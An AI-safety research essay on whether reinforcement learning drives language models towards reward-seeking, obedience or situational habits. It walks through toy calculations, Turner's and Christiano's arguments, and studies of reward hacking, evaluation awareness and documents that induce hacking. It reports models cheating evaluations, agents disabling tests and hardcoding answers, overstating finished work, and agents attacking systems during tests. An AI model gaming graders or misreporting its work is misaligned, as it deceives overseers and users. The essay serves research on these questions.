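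When a model trains on many kinds of task, practice on one also helps on the others. In the main example, reasoning about the grader transfers well but specific skills barely transfer, so adding tasks speeds up reward-seeking much more than the alternative. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more kinds of task it takes for reward-seeking to prevail, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with up to 10,000 unequal environments gave the same general pattern. The post's hypothesis is that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely.

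Ngo had counted variety in training as a point for obedience, which doesn't really contradict the toy model. The toy model compares reward-seeking with tricks that work on only one task. Following instructions also carries over from task to task, so varied training should favour it over those tricks for the same reason. One commenter noted that arithmetic probably generalises well too, without being reward-seeking. Varied training helps explain why a model might acquire some general aim, but we still need the extra reward from predicting the grader's mistakes to explain why that aim would be reward rather than obedience.

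The post says readers shouldn't take its details too seriously. It assumes that each attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, and that getting better at the task doesn't help attempts that reason about the grader, which it calls probably pretty unrealistic. A footnote says that reward-seeking is always a fit strategy only if the model is intelligent enough and can infer the reward, so the post treats the ignorance Ngo describes as an exception. Another commenter wanted the post to account for how hard each skill is to learn. If reasoning about the grader merely draws on skills that the model needs anyway, why would training develop both? The post recommends testing this on small models where researchers can set the advantages deliberately, and calls it doubtful that anyone could disentangle them in an existing training run.

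### A calculation with invented numbers

A small calculation, given here as an illustration, shows how knowledge of the rater enters. Imagine that a model sometimes acts on rating-seeking and sometimes on instruction-following, and that training shifts the balance towards whichever earns more. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of training cases on which the two conflict, and $p$ the chance that the model correctly predicts the rater on such a case, which earns it one extra point. Let $c$ be the average cost of trying, charged on every case: wrong guesses on ordinary tasks, say, and reasoning that could have gone into the work. With $\eta$ for the size of each training step, the log-odds of rating-seeking over instruction-following change at each update by

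$$\eta\,(\varepsilon p - c).$$

Rating-seeking gains ground only if $p > c/\varepsilon$. Suppose that 2% of cases conflict and the cost is half a per cent of a point, so $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $c = 0.005$. Break-even is then $p = 0.25$. Let $\eta = 0.1$, and let the odds start at 99 to 1 against rating-seeking. The outcome after 4,600 updates depends entirely on how well the model can predict the rater:

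| Chance of predicting the rater ($p$) | Net gain per case ($\varepsilon p - c$) | Odds against rating-seeking after 4,600 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.003 | about 390 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 99 to 1 |
| 0.50 | +0.005 | about 10 to 1 |
| 0.75 | +0.010 | about even |

The last row follows from dividing $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ by a gain of $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$ per update.

Ngo's claim that a model knows little about its overseer early on means that $p$ is low, and at $p = 0.1$ training strengthens obedience. Christiano's predictable errors are the product $\varepsilon p$, and his point about reusing machinery is a reason to expect a small $c$. Both can therefore be right about the same model at different times. Suppose $p$ stays at 0.1 for the first 4,600 updates and then jumps to 0.75. Rating-seeking then starts from odds of 390 to 1 against and needs about 6,000 further updates to reach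 even odds, compared with 4,600 if $p$ had been 0.75 from the start. Under these assumptions, a long period of ignorance about the overseer delays the shift to rating-seeking but doesn't prevent it.

Better grading can prevent a model from learning to seek high ratings. If the developer fixes three quarters of the conflicting cases, $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.005, and even a model that predicts the rater perfectly gains nothing overall. Christiano's conclusion that training ends at the instrumental policy regardless of the starting point holds here whenever $\varepsilon p$ is above $c$. It would not hold if graders made few predictable mistakes or if the penalty for thinking about them were large.

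The formula assumes that $\varepsilon$, $p$ and $c$ stay fixed, and that rating-seeking gains at the same rate however rare it is. The latter assumption is generous. As Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explains, in the basic form of RL the change to a strategy depends on how much better than average it scores and also on how often the model tries it. With only two strategies, and $w$ again for the share of attempts that are rating-seeking, the change per update becomes

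$$2\eta\,w(1-w)\,(\varepsilon p - c).$$

When the model tries the strategy once in a hundred attempts, this is about fifty times smaller. With $p = 0.75$ as before, parity takes about 54,000 updates instead of 4,600. If the starting odds are 9,999 to 1 against, the simpler formula gives about 9,200 updates and this one gives five million. A strategy that the model hardly ever tries may not have time to win in a real training run, even if it would win eventually, so the model's early ignorance matters more than the table suggests.

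Geodesic simulated a similar contest between honest work, which solves 80% of tasks, and hacking, which always succeeds. When the two began equally common, the simulated model learned to hack. When hacking began rare, the model learned honest work first and turned to hacking only after much more training. Chance also mattered, because real training estimates each update from a limited number of attempts. From some starting points that were safe on average, the model still learned to hack when it happened to try hacking early. Geodesic cautions that these toy simulations don't prove that language models behave this way.

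Both formulas leave out a model that writes long answers only because long answers have scored well. It doesn't predict anything about the rater, so its $p$ is zero and it incurs no penalty for trying, but it still gets the extra reward whenever the rater is biased towards long answers.

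## The case that training instils habits instead of either goal

The cases for obedience and for rating-seeking both depend on the idea that training gives a model a fairly general aim. A third view is that training leaves the model with a collection of habits that were rewarded in particular situations, without a shared goal of obeying or scoring well. The "kludges" in Mallen's behavioral selection model are motives of this kind.

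The best-known argument for this view is in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the safety researcher Alex Turner. Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press changes the robot's network, making it more likely to act the same way in similar situations. The robot acquires routines, such as grabbing whatever looks like rubbish in the middle of its view, before it knows anything about the button.

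Turner asks why the robot would want to press the button even after it later works out what the button does. Training has shaped its choices around rubbish, so it has no existing drive that pressing the button would satisfy. It even has a reason not to press it, because doing so would make it a robot that presses buttons, and less rubbish would reach the bin.

That last step requires a robot with a goal about where rubbish ends up, not just a set of routines. Turner's claim therefore allows for trained systems to have goals, but he expects those goals to form around things that regularly accompanied reward, before reward itself can become a goal.

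### Where Turner agrees with Ngo

Turner and Ngo both think that a system early in training isn't thinking about reward, and both draw the comparison with evolution. But Ngo expected the system to learn obedience instead, while Turner's argument gives no reason to expect obedience in particular. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal. In the averaging-function example, high scores go along with doing what the user asked, but they might also go along with adding a check at the top of the function or writing a confident summary, so any of these could become a habit.

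Turner also considers the worry that varied training favours reward-seeking, because thinking about reward can help with every task. He replies that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. His reply doesn't answer Christiano's point about predictable grading mistakes, where doing the activity and getting the reward are no longer the same thing.

In November 2022, Turner also corrected the essay, which had described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before the rewarded act. He wrote that this is not true in general, and changed the text to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The update rule raises the probability of an output through whichever parameters can raise it, including some that contributed little to producing it. So even if a model wasn't thinking about reward when it was rewarded, we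 can't infer that it never will.

A note from September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and don't have the agent plan with a learned model of the world. Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms, and the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* asked for proofs or experiments to show how broad that range is. The essay can still apply to language models, because developers commonly train them with policy-gradient methods.

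Pretraining complicates the case for habits. In 2022 Turner said he had not yet analysed what happens when RL starts from a pretrained language model. He later stopped endorsing the argument that a system can't learn to seek reward early in training because it doesn't know about reward. His reason was that language models learn the concept from text before RL begins. If a model already reasons about reward sometimes, RL could strengthen that reasoning through the mechanism he describes. He still doubts that ordinary RL will produce a model that values the reward signal for its own sake, but he thinks it more likely than he did in 2022.

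That prediction is narrow, because Turner doesn't count reward hacking, such as writing expected answers into code, as valuing the signal. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay and ranked it among the best posts of its year, later stressed that its main point is compatible with a great deal of reward-seeking. Reward doesn't become a model's goal by definition, but it may become one. He considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of unit tests a real example of reward-seeking.

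### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

In 2026 researchers argued about how far the habit view fits current models. The dispute began with a distinction between *reward-instilled reflexes* and *flexible reward-pursuit*. A reflex persists after the model learns something that makes it pointless. In flexible pursuit, the model changes its methods to keep getting reward.

Suppose every sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) used in training had the same flaw, and exploiting it always helped. A model with a reflex would start each session by typing the command that used to work, even on machines where it can't, and would try it again later. If the command failed, a model flexibly pursuing a goal would look for another way out. OpenAI's agents behaved much more like the second model in 2026, when they chained together several kinds of attack to break into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during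 a cybersecurity test.

The evidence for habits comes mostly from what models do after a user objects, because a model that wanted to satisfy the user would stop. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has several verbal mannerisms, which it may have picked up because a model that judged its answers in training scored answers containing them higher. If a user tells Fable that a mannerism is irritating, it can agree, explain why with accurate details the user never mentioned, and then use the mannerism again. Some users report that Claude Opus models likewise keep overstating how much of a job they have finished after users object.

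These are individual reports, and nobody has measured how often the habits survive a complaint. They also don't rule out reward-seeking, because the judge may only check whether an answer has certain features. A model seeking that judge's approval would keep the mannerism whatever the user said, as would a model acting out of habit. If the judge instead looked for signs that the user was satisfied, a model with an accurate picture of it would drop the mannerism after a complaint.

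The two come apart when the grader's preference changes and the model knows it. Take a model whose training rewarded long answers:

| What the model learned | It learns that the grader now prefers short answers | The user asks for short answers, but the model thinks the grader still prefers long ones |
|---|---|---|
| To follow instructions | Length still depends on what the user wants | Answers get shorter |
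| To seek reward | Answers get shorter | Answers stay long |
| A habit of writing long answers | Answers stay long | Answers stay long |

A reward-seeker could change its behaviour as soon as it learned of the new preference, while a habit would fade only as further training rewarded shorter answers. The test requires the model to believe what it is told about the grader, because a reward-seeker that didn't believe it would look like a model acting from habit.

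User complaints belong in the last column, because habit and reward-seeking predict the same thing there. When Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed the grader preferred, the models' behaviour shifted towards that preference, which fixed habits alone can't easily explain.

One of that study's researchers cited the result against the reflex account, which they called empirically wrong for a growing number of models. The person who had drawn the distinction replied that they were already convinced that models adapt to what they believe graders want. They said this happens in some contexts, but that the unwanted behaviour they saw in everyday use was almost entirely reflex. The researcher found this much more reasonable than the original argument had sounded, but complained that it was hard to tell what evidence would count against it.

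Others doubted that there is a sharp line between a reflex and the pursuit of a goal. More varied training might make a reflex respond to more features of a situation, until it became difficult to say how it differed from pursuit. A toad's brain also consists of simple responses, and so, on some accounts, does a human's. This is a fair objection to treating reflex and pursuit as different mechanisms, but it doesn't affect the test in the table, which only measures how much the behaviour changes with the model's beliefs.

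### Habits that depend on the situation

The same model can behave differently in different settings. When METR, an evaluation organisation, tested how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, Sol cheated so much that METR could not give it a meaningful score. Yet the proponent of the reflex account used Sol almost every day for programming and could not recall seeing it cheat. A model that looked for a grader in every conversation would waste a lot of time searching for answer keys that don't exist.

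Their explanation was that Sol recognises situations that look like exams. They had noticed something similar when they asked Claude models to improve a piece of work and showed them a numerical score after each attempt. The models optimised for the score and ignored everything it left out. When they instead gave Claude the scoring guide as a description of what they wanted, without any scores, the results were slightly worse against the guide but much closer to what they wanted. They had not studied this systematically.

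Graded tasks also often leave the model working alone for a long time, whereas in ordinary use a programmer corrects it every few minutes. One user who left coding agents running until several hundred tests passed found that they had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and written fixed answers for ten others. The same user saw little misbehaviour when supervising closely. So the length of the run might matter more than whether the task looks graded.

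A model that cheats on tests but behaves well as a programmer in ordinary use may be seeking reward in both cases. Developers also train models on realistic requests, with graders that apply many criteria at once. A model can't easily guess what such a grader will reward, so the simplest way to score well may be to do what the user wants. Sol's user took its skill at software design as a sign that ability carries over from graded tasks while cheating doesn't. The critic said that OpenAI may well have used model graders to train for good design directly.

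*rl creates split personas*, a 2026 essay, proposes how training could instil habits that depend on the situation. When a model earns reward by hacking, it learns both that hacking is acceptable in general and that hacking is acceptable in situations like this one. Training on other tasks cancels much of the general lesson but leaves parts of the narrower one.

A simple formula (not the essay's own) shows how this could happen. Let the log-odds of hacking be $a + bz$, where $z$ is 1 in situations that resemble the hackable tasks and 0 elsewhere. Rewarded hacks raise both $a$ and $b$, while penalties on ordinary tasks, where $z = 0$, lower only $a$. If training ends with $a = -6$ and $b = 8$, the model hacks about 0.25% of the time in ordinary situations and 88% of the time in situations that resemble the hackable tasks. More safety training on ordinary tasks would lower $a$ further, but training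 on hackable tasks could offset this by raising $b$.

The essay applies this to beliefs as well as actions. In one of the hacking incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude was on the real internet but decided it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities that certified its connections. It then uploaded a malicious software package, and when automated scanners installed it, Claude took them for scripted actors in the test. The essay suggests that training had never rewarded a model for concluding that a setting like this was real. A belief that persists despite so much contrary evidence looks like a habit, though the behaviour it led to was fairly flexible.

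To distinguish this account from grader-pleasing, the essay's author imagines training a model to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word) whenever a request contains "banana". If the model works by pleasing graders, it should believe that some grader likes one-token answers to such requests. The author doubts that it would, and thinks it would simply have learned what to do when the word appears.

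Their account less easily explains why models talk about graders more as RL goes on. The author guesses, with about 30% confidence, that models use "the grader would want this" as an all-purpose justification for whatever they have learned to do. A commenter's simpler explanation is that reasoning about graders goes along with higher reward by the end of training, so RL may strengthen it because it works.

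An experiment by Anthropic suggests that even flexible reward-seeking can depend on the situation. The company's August 2026 risk report, as quoted in the comments on *rl creates split personas*, describes training an early RL snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The resulting model did whatever it believed would earn a high reward on the current task, even when that was harmful or plainly against the developer's wishes. It appeared aligned when nothing suggested a reward or a grader. Because Anthropic chose the hacks deliberately, the result shows that training can produce such a model, but not how often ordinary training does.

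The split-personas essay also proposes a test of whether a trained behaviour depends on a belief about the grader. Researchers would take a model that already reasons a great deal about graders and train it to use very simple language whenever a user mentions a giraffe. They would then check whether the model explains the behaviour by saying that the grader wants simple language in those cases. If it can't name that preference, it probably learned the behaviour as a habit. A correct answer would be harder to interpret, because the model might have noticed its own habit and guessed the reason.

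## What a model knows about its overseer before reinforcement learning

Ngo's argument needs a factual premise: early in training, a model knows little about its overseer. Turner once relied on something similar and later gave it up. But knowledge of an overseer comes in parts, and a model can have some of them without the others. For a model that is about to fix the averaging function, the parts are:

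1. The concept of reward and graders: a person or program can score an output.
2. A general fact about training: developers train language models on such scores.
3. Recognition of the present case: this request has gone to one of those language models, and something may score the answer.
4. A prediction about this grader: it will run three tests, say, and one of them is wrong.

A model needs something like all four to aim at its score, so Ngo's argument survives if even one is missing when RL begins. Only the prediction lets a model profit from a grader's mistakes. (It is the $p$ of the earlier calculation.)

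### What pretraining text supplies

An agent that learns CoastRunners from scratch observes only the game, so it would have to invent the idea of a designer before it could think about one. Ngo's premise is almost certainly true of such an agent.

Before its first reward, a language model can already have the concept of a grader and know that training pushes models toward outputs the grader scores highly. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taken out of context* that pretraining data includes academic papers, code and tweets that describe how developers train and test language models. For example, a paper might contain the words "because the reward model preferred long answers, the policy learned to write longer ones". A network that represents what reward models do will assign more probability to the word "longer", so pretraining strengthens that representation, just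 as it strengthens what the network learns about chemistry from chemistry papers.

How much of this text a model is trained on depends on when its developers collected the training data. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) compares two families of small open models. The corpus for the older family, Pythia, predates the spread of chatbot transcripts, while the corpus for the newer one, OLMo 2, includes them. A team at the UK AI Security Institute writes in the post *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that documents about reward hacking could easily end up in pretraining data, or may already be there.

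### Acting on a fact that the prompt leaves out

A model may have read a fact but not use it when the prompt doesn't mention it. Berglund and colleagues call the ability to use such a fact *out-of-context reasoning*. To test it, they finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", without any examples of Pangolin's answers. Then they asked the model how Pangolin would reply to an ordinary English question. A model that had absorbed the description should reply in German.

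After finetuning on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before finetuning. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, it reached 17%. When the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so that the model had to combine two documents, the best model reached 9%. Even the smallest models could recite the descriptions well, so the difficulty was in acting on them, which larger models did better.

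These scores measure an ability that a model would need in order to apply what it has read about graders. They don't measure knowledge of graders. A further experiment comes closer to the question, because it adds RL. Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model, to write film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward

$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{is\_german}(y),$$

where the sentiment score lies between 0 and 1 and the second term is 1 for a German answer and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. A model that had read the descriptions of Pangolin was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 updates, and its reward reached 9.16. A control model, finetuned on the same data minus those descriptions, wrote ever more positive reviews in English and levelled off at about 0.95.

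The model didn't need to think about reward for this to happen, since the documents described Pangolin and not the scoring rule. The documents made the model try German now and then, and RL reinforced those attempts. As in Geodesic's toy models, RL can only strengthen a strategy that the model sometimes tries. After RL, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, which looks more like one of the habits Turner describes than like a plan.

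### Recognising the present case

Berglund and colleagues call a model situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build models like it, can tell which stage of that process it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. They illustrate the last condition with an example in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. A pretrained model could likewise know a great deal about language models without applying any of it to itself.

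They thought that base models (models that have only been pretrained) at the level of GPT-3 had weak situational awareness at best. Wheaton thought pretraining was unlikely to produce it at all. Berglund and colleagues were less sure, because including itself might make a model's picture of the world more accurate, and might even help it predict text.

In 2024 Laine and others published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that base models score above chance when they state facts about their own situation, and that instruction-tuned models score noticeably higher. The paper's own comparison of base and tuned models also suggests that later training strengthens self-knowledge they already had. Scoring above chance is a low bar, but it is evidence against the idea that a model begins RL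 with no self-knowledge.

Šekrst's results concern the voice a model adopts by default, which differs from the facts it can report if someone asks. A base model continues text by all sorts of writers, so there is little reason to expect it to speak as an AI. Šekrst studied 66 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2. The standard formula in which a chatbot denies being conscious was almost absent from the pretraining text, and the models spoke as an AI by default only after instruction tuning. Even then, the tuned model described a typical human day when asked for its own diary, and it largely reverted to base-model behaviour without the chat template, the formatting that marks whose turn it is. The largest of these models has 1.4 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

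This matters less in practice because instruction tuning, which trains the model on dialogues between a user and an AI assistant, usually comes before RL.

One can also look for recognition inside the network. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, took 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and recorded the network's internal activations $a_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$. The average difference gives a direction,

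$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left[a_\ell(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a_\ell(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\right],$$

and the position of a new prompt along it indicates whether the network represents that prompt as coming from a user or from a test. They then tried it on real conversations and on questions from published benchmarks. In each of six finished models, the best layer ranked a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random conversation over 70% of the time.

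For two Olmo 3 models, they could repeat this at several stages of training. The distinction was already there in the base models, grew clearer with instruction tuning and then stayed about the same. The models rarely put it into words. They used a separate model to check the larger Olmo model's answers to an honesty benchmark for signs of awareness. It found them in 0.9% of answers from the base model, 3.4% after instruction tuning and 6.1% from the final reasoning version.

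I would treat the internal measurements with caution. Benchmark questions differ from chats in both style and purpose, so the direction may partly track style. It also barely predicted which answers would mention a test, doing little better than a random direction. Still, the base-model result makes it hard to claim that recognition first appears during RL. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), which used similar probes, reports in its title that the signal grows predictably with scale.

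There is little evidence about the remaining part, predicting what a particular grader will reward, in models that have had no RL. Pretraining text can supply general expectations, such as that raters tend to like confident answers or that test suites often check an empty list, but it can't describe a private grader that a developer wrote last week. Højmark and colleagues cite snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training that speculate about what a hypothetical grader probably checks and tailor their output to it, but this doesn't show how often the guesses are right. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), which tests base models on tasks where they must act, finds that they rarely use outside network access in ways that might cheat the evaluation. They may not be looking for ways to satisfy a grader, or they may not be skilled enough to try.

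### Anthropic's documents about reward hacking

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic tested whether reading about reward hacking is enough to change a model's behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of invented documents. In the "Pro-Reward Hacking" set, Claude aims to maximise reward above all else and always hacks when it can, and Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit. In the "Anti-Reward Hacking" set, Claude aims to fulfil the user's intent and never hacks, the environments are secure, and following that intent is the most efficient way to maximise reward. Neither set contains a demonstration of a hack. Both use words about reward and machine learning at similar rates, so a difference between models trained on them should come from the claims and not the vocabulary.

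They continued the training of several pretrained models on one set or the other, for three passes through 150 million tokens of Pro documents or 92 million of Anti documents. (Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, so the difference in size probably matters little.) They then gave the models tasks that tempt them to hack, such as writing a glowing technical review of a phone from its specifications, with a scratchpad that the prompt described as hidden from oversight. Other models judged whether each answer met a description of the hack and whether the scratchpad reasoned about maximising reward. The results for the largest model in one series, XL, and for a separate Haiku model were:

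| Model and measure | Before the documents | After Pro documents | After Anti documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Reading the documents changed behaviour by a few percentage points. The Pro documents increased reward-seeking reasoning more in larger models. The hacking results were less regular. Pro documents did not increase hacking in the second-largest model, and Hu and colleagues don't know why. Some of the behaviours counted as hacks are also mild, such as using a few too many superlatives in a review, which an honest reviewer might do.

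With the Anti documents, reasoning about reward became more common in XL while hacking became rarer. Hu and colleagues attribute the extra reasoning to documents explaining that following the user's intent maximises reward. A reward-seeker with that belief would behave this way, but so would a model imitating the well-behaved Claude in the documents. The experiment can't separate these explanations or isolate the effect of knowledge, because each set of documents changes both the description of Claude's character and the account of what earns reward.

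Hu and colleagues next gave the Haiku models further training. The lightest version, RL that rewarded only answer format, left the effects largely intact. Pro documents increased deception on the tempting tasks and made the model more likely to echo a user's politics. On Python problems where the prompt showed the grading code and its weakness, the Pro model tried to overwrite the test function in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model that had read neither set and 0.01% for the Anti model. The Pro model succeeded in 0.03% of cases, and the other two never succeeded.

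More realistic training removed most of these effects. Some models received supervised training on conversations with an assistant, and others received RL for being helpful, honest and harmless. Attempts to overwrite tests fell to zero, or to a rate indistinguishable from zero, in every case. The increase in deception also disappeared, except under one version of the RL, where deceptive reasoning remained at 1.5% compared with a baseline of 0.1%. Pro models still hacked slightly more than the others, though some of these differences may be noise. Anti models still hacked less after the RL but not after the supervised training. The remaining effects were substantially weaker than before.

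Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary. They also exposed the models to these claims in a far more concentrated form than ordinary pretraining would, all at the end. Even concentrated exposure may not change how a model interprets later training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The documents did not prevent the broader misalignment that can follow from learning to hack.

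### Models that have read little about AI

A more direct test of Ngo's premise would be to remove the model's knowledge of its overseer and see whether RL still produces reward-seeking. None of the studies considered here has done this in full, but several have done part of it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one of them they used a list of blocked terms to filter out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, and replaced those with other text. They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, with one aligned and one misaligned choice. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. On a second set of questions the figures were 40% and 22%. Filtering had little effect on general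 ability. (They also tried adding stories of well-behaved AI, which worked better.)

What a model reads about AI therefore affects how it expects an AI to act, but this does not show that the model learns to seek reward. The scenarios concern behavior such as avoiding shutdown and gaining resources, which a model could choose because it had read about fictional machines doing the same, even if it had no concept of a grader. The filter also left basic knowledge about AI in place. Tice and colleagues later applied instruction tuning and training on pairs of better and worse answers, but no RL with checkable rewards, so their models never had the kind of training in which seeking reward would be an advantage.

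A more drastic way to filter training text is by date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, before digital computers existed. They taught it to answer requests using examples drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. Then they trained it on Claude Sonnet 4.6's preferences about its answers, and its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this stage, an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common on the modern web.

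Talkie shows that a model with almost no knowledge of AI can get much better at following instructions, and can learn a judge's tastes in the process. Ngo would expect the improvement in instruction-following. The listicles fit the habit view at least as well as Christiano's, since the model had hardly any material for forming a theory of its judge. It did have some later knowledge, including a little about the Second World War, because some later text got through the filter. Levine and colleagues also built a matching model trained on modern web text, which would make a good comparison, but they did not measure reward-seeking in either model.

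*Countdown-Code* (2026) instead removed examples of reward hacking from the supervised training data for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before RL. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout RL, while the model's real success rate kept improving. The model's pretraining had not changed, so any knowledge about graders from that stage was still available. In this setting, examples of hacking mattered much more than background knowledge. This study also measured hacking, not reward-seeking.

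### Knowing about reward and using it

A defender of Ngo can accept most of this and reply that knowing about reward is different from using it to choose actions. Pretraining also teaches a model how fraud works, and nobody concludes that the model aims to commit fraud. So a model may know what a grader is, and even recognise that one is present, but still choose its actions based on what the user asked for.

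There is decent evidence that what a model believes about its grader doesn't fully determine how much it acts on those beliefs. Højmark and colleagues gave an early and a late o3 checkpoint the same beliefs about a grader, and the early one acted on them much less. Research is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing a model's statements that it is being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. It also cites work in which changing awareness inside the network did shift safety-relevant behaviour, by amounts and in directions that varied between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, found that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly under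 RL unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks, but OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried a tendency to hack over to new problems much more readily.

But the reply gives up ignorance as the explanation for why a model doesn't aim at reward. If the model has the knowledge, the defender has to explain why training doesn't teach the model to use it when that would increase its reward. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, presses this point in Cold Takes' *appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative ai*. She challenges sceptics to find a capability that some RL procedure would favour, predict that the model will do some other particular thing instead, and then show that it does. She expects most people to think such results would be very hard to produce. Slow learning in Qwen models doesn't meet the challenge, because nobody predicted what they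 would come to pursue instead. The Pangolin experiment supports her view, since within 500 updates RL had taught the model to use what it had read.

How often a model reasons about reward at the start of reinforcement learning may matter more than whether it can. Haiku's figures give a rough illustration when used in the slower of the two formulas from the earlier calculation, with its invented payoffs and a model that predicts the rater correctly three times in four. A model that starts by seeking ratings in 0.1% of its attempts, as Haiku's reasoning did before the documents, takes about 506,000 updates to reach half of all attempts. One that starts at 4.5%, Haiku's figure after the Pro documents, takes about 14,000. Both models know what reward is, but only the second would come to seek ratings in most of its attempts during a run of 50,000 updates.

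In a small experiment, Hu and colleagues took models that had been trained on the documents and then given supervised training to be helpful. After the supervised training, none of the models reasoned about reward often. They then went through RL with a grader that accepted hacks as well as honest solutions. Every model hacked more by the end, but those trained on the Pro documents reasoned about reward substantially more often than the rest, so supervised training had hidden the effect of the documents without removing it.

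## Whether reacting to labelling errors shows a model of the overseer

In his reply to Ngo, Christiano said that models in 2021 responded to quirks of labelling and evaluation, and that they could more or less build simple models of how developers oversaw them. Experiments from the time support the first claim well. The second doesn't follow from it, because training can make a model respond to a quirk even if the model has no information that the quirk exists.

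If raters prefer longer answers, RL makes long answers more common whether or not the policy has a model of the raters' preferences, so we can't use answer length to determine whether it has one.

The policy's response to new information about the grader is more revealing. Unlike a policy that has only learned a correlation, one with a model of its overseer can exploit a bias that has been described to it, even if that bias has never earned it any reward.

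### What researchers had seen by 2021

Christiano had worked on some of the best-known examples himself. For the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, he, Leike and colleagues had people without special expertise compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and trained the agent towards the behaviour those people preferred. The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about this work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

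The post describes this as a policy that tricks its evaluators. It did have that effect, but the robot needed no concept of a camera or a person watching. While it was moving more or less at random, its hand would sometimes have ended up in front of the object. Raters preferred those clips, and training made that position more common. To fix this, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene as visual cues for the raters. The robot would have changed its behaviour after that whether or not it understood its raters, because the old position no longer earned reward.

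Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers picked the best of four summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and RL trained the policy on the reward model's scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original GPT-2. After 60,000 labels, the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news.

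Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and they had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying. When they checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 and 29 of the trained policy's were accurate, compared with six in each for the original model. But accuracy alone doesn't explain why labellers preferred copies to good summaries written by people, so they also suspect that some labellers were mainly checking for copying because that is quick.

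On either explanation, the policy didn't have to know anything about hurried labellers. The original model sometimes copied, and training reinforced copying because copies scored well. The policy copied the first three words of Reddit posts 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". This looks like judgement, but the original model also avoided copying these openings, so RL may not have taught the policy to skip them.

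How much the model copied also depended heavily on its starting point. When Ziegler and colleagues trained it on human-written summaries before applying RL, it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news. If the model had worked out that labellers liked copies, it would have had a reason to copy from either starting point, though the penalty for drifting would have held it back somewhat. The difference fits better with RL strengthening whatever the model already tended to do.

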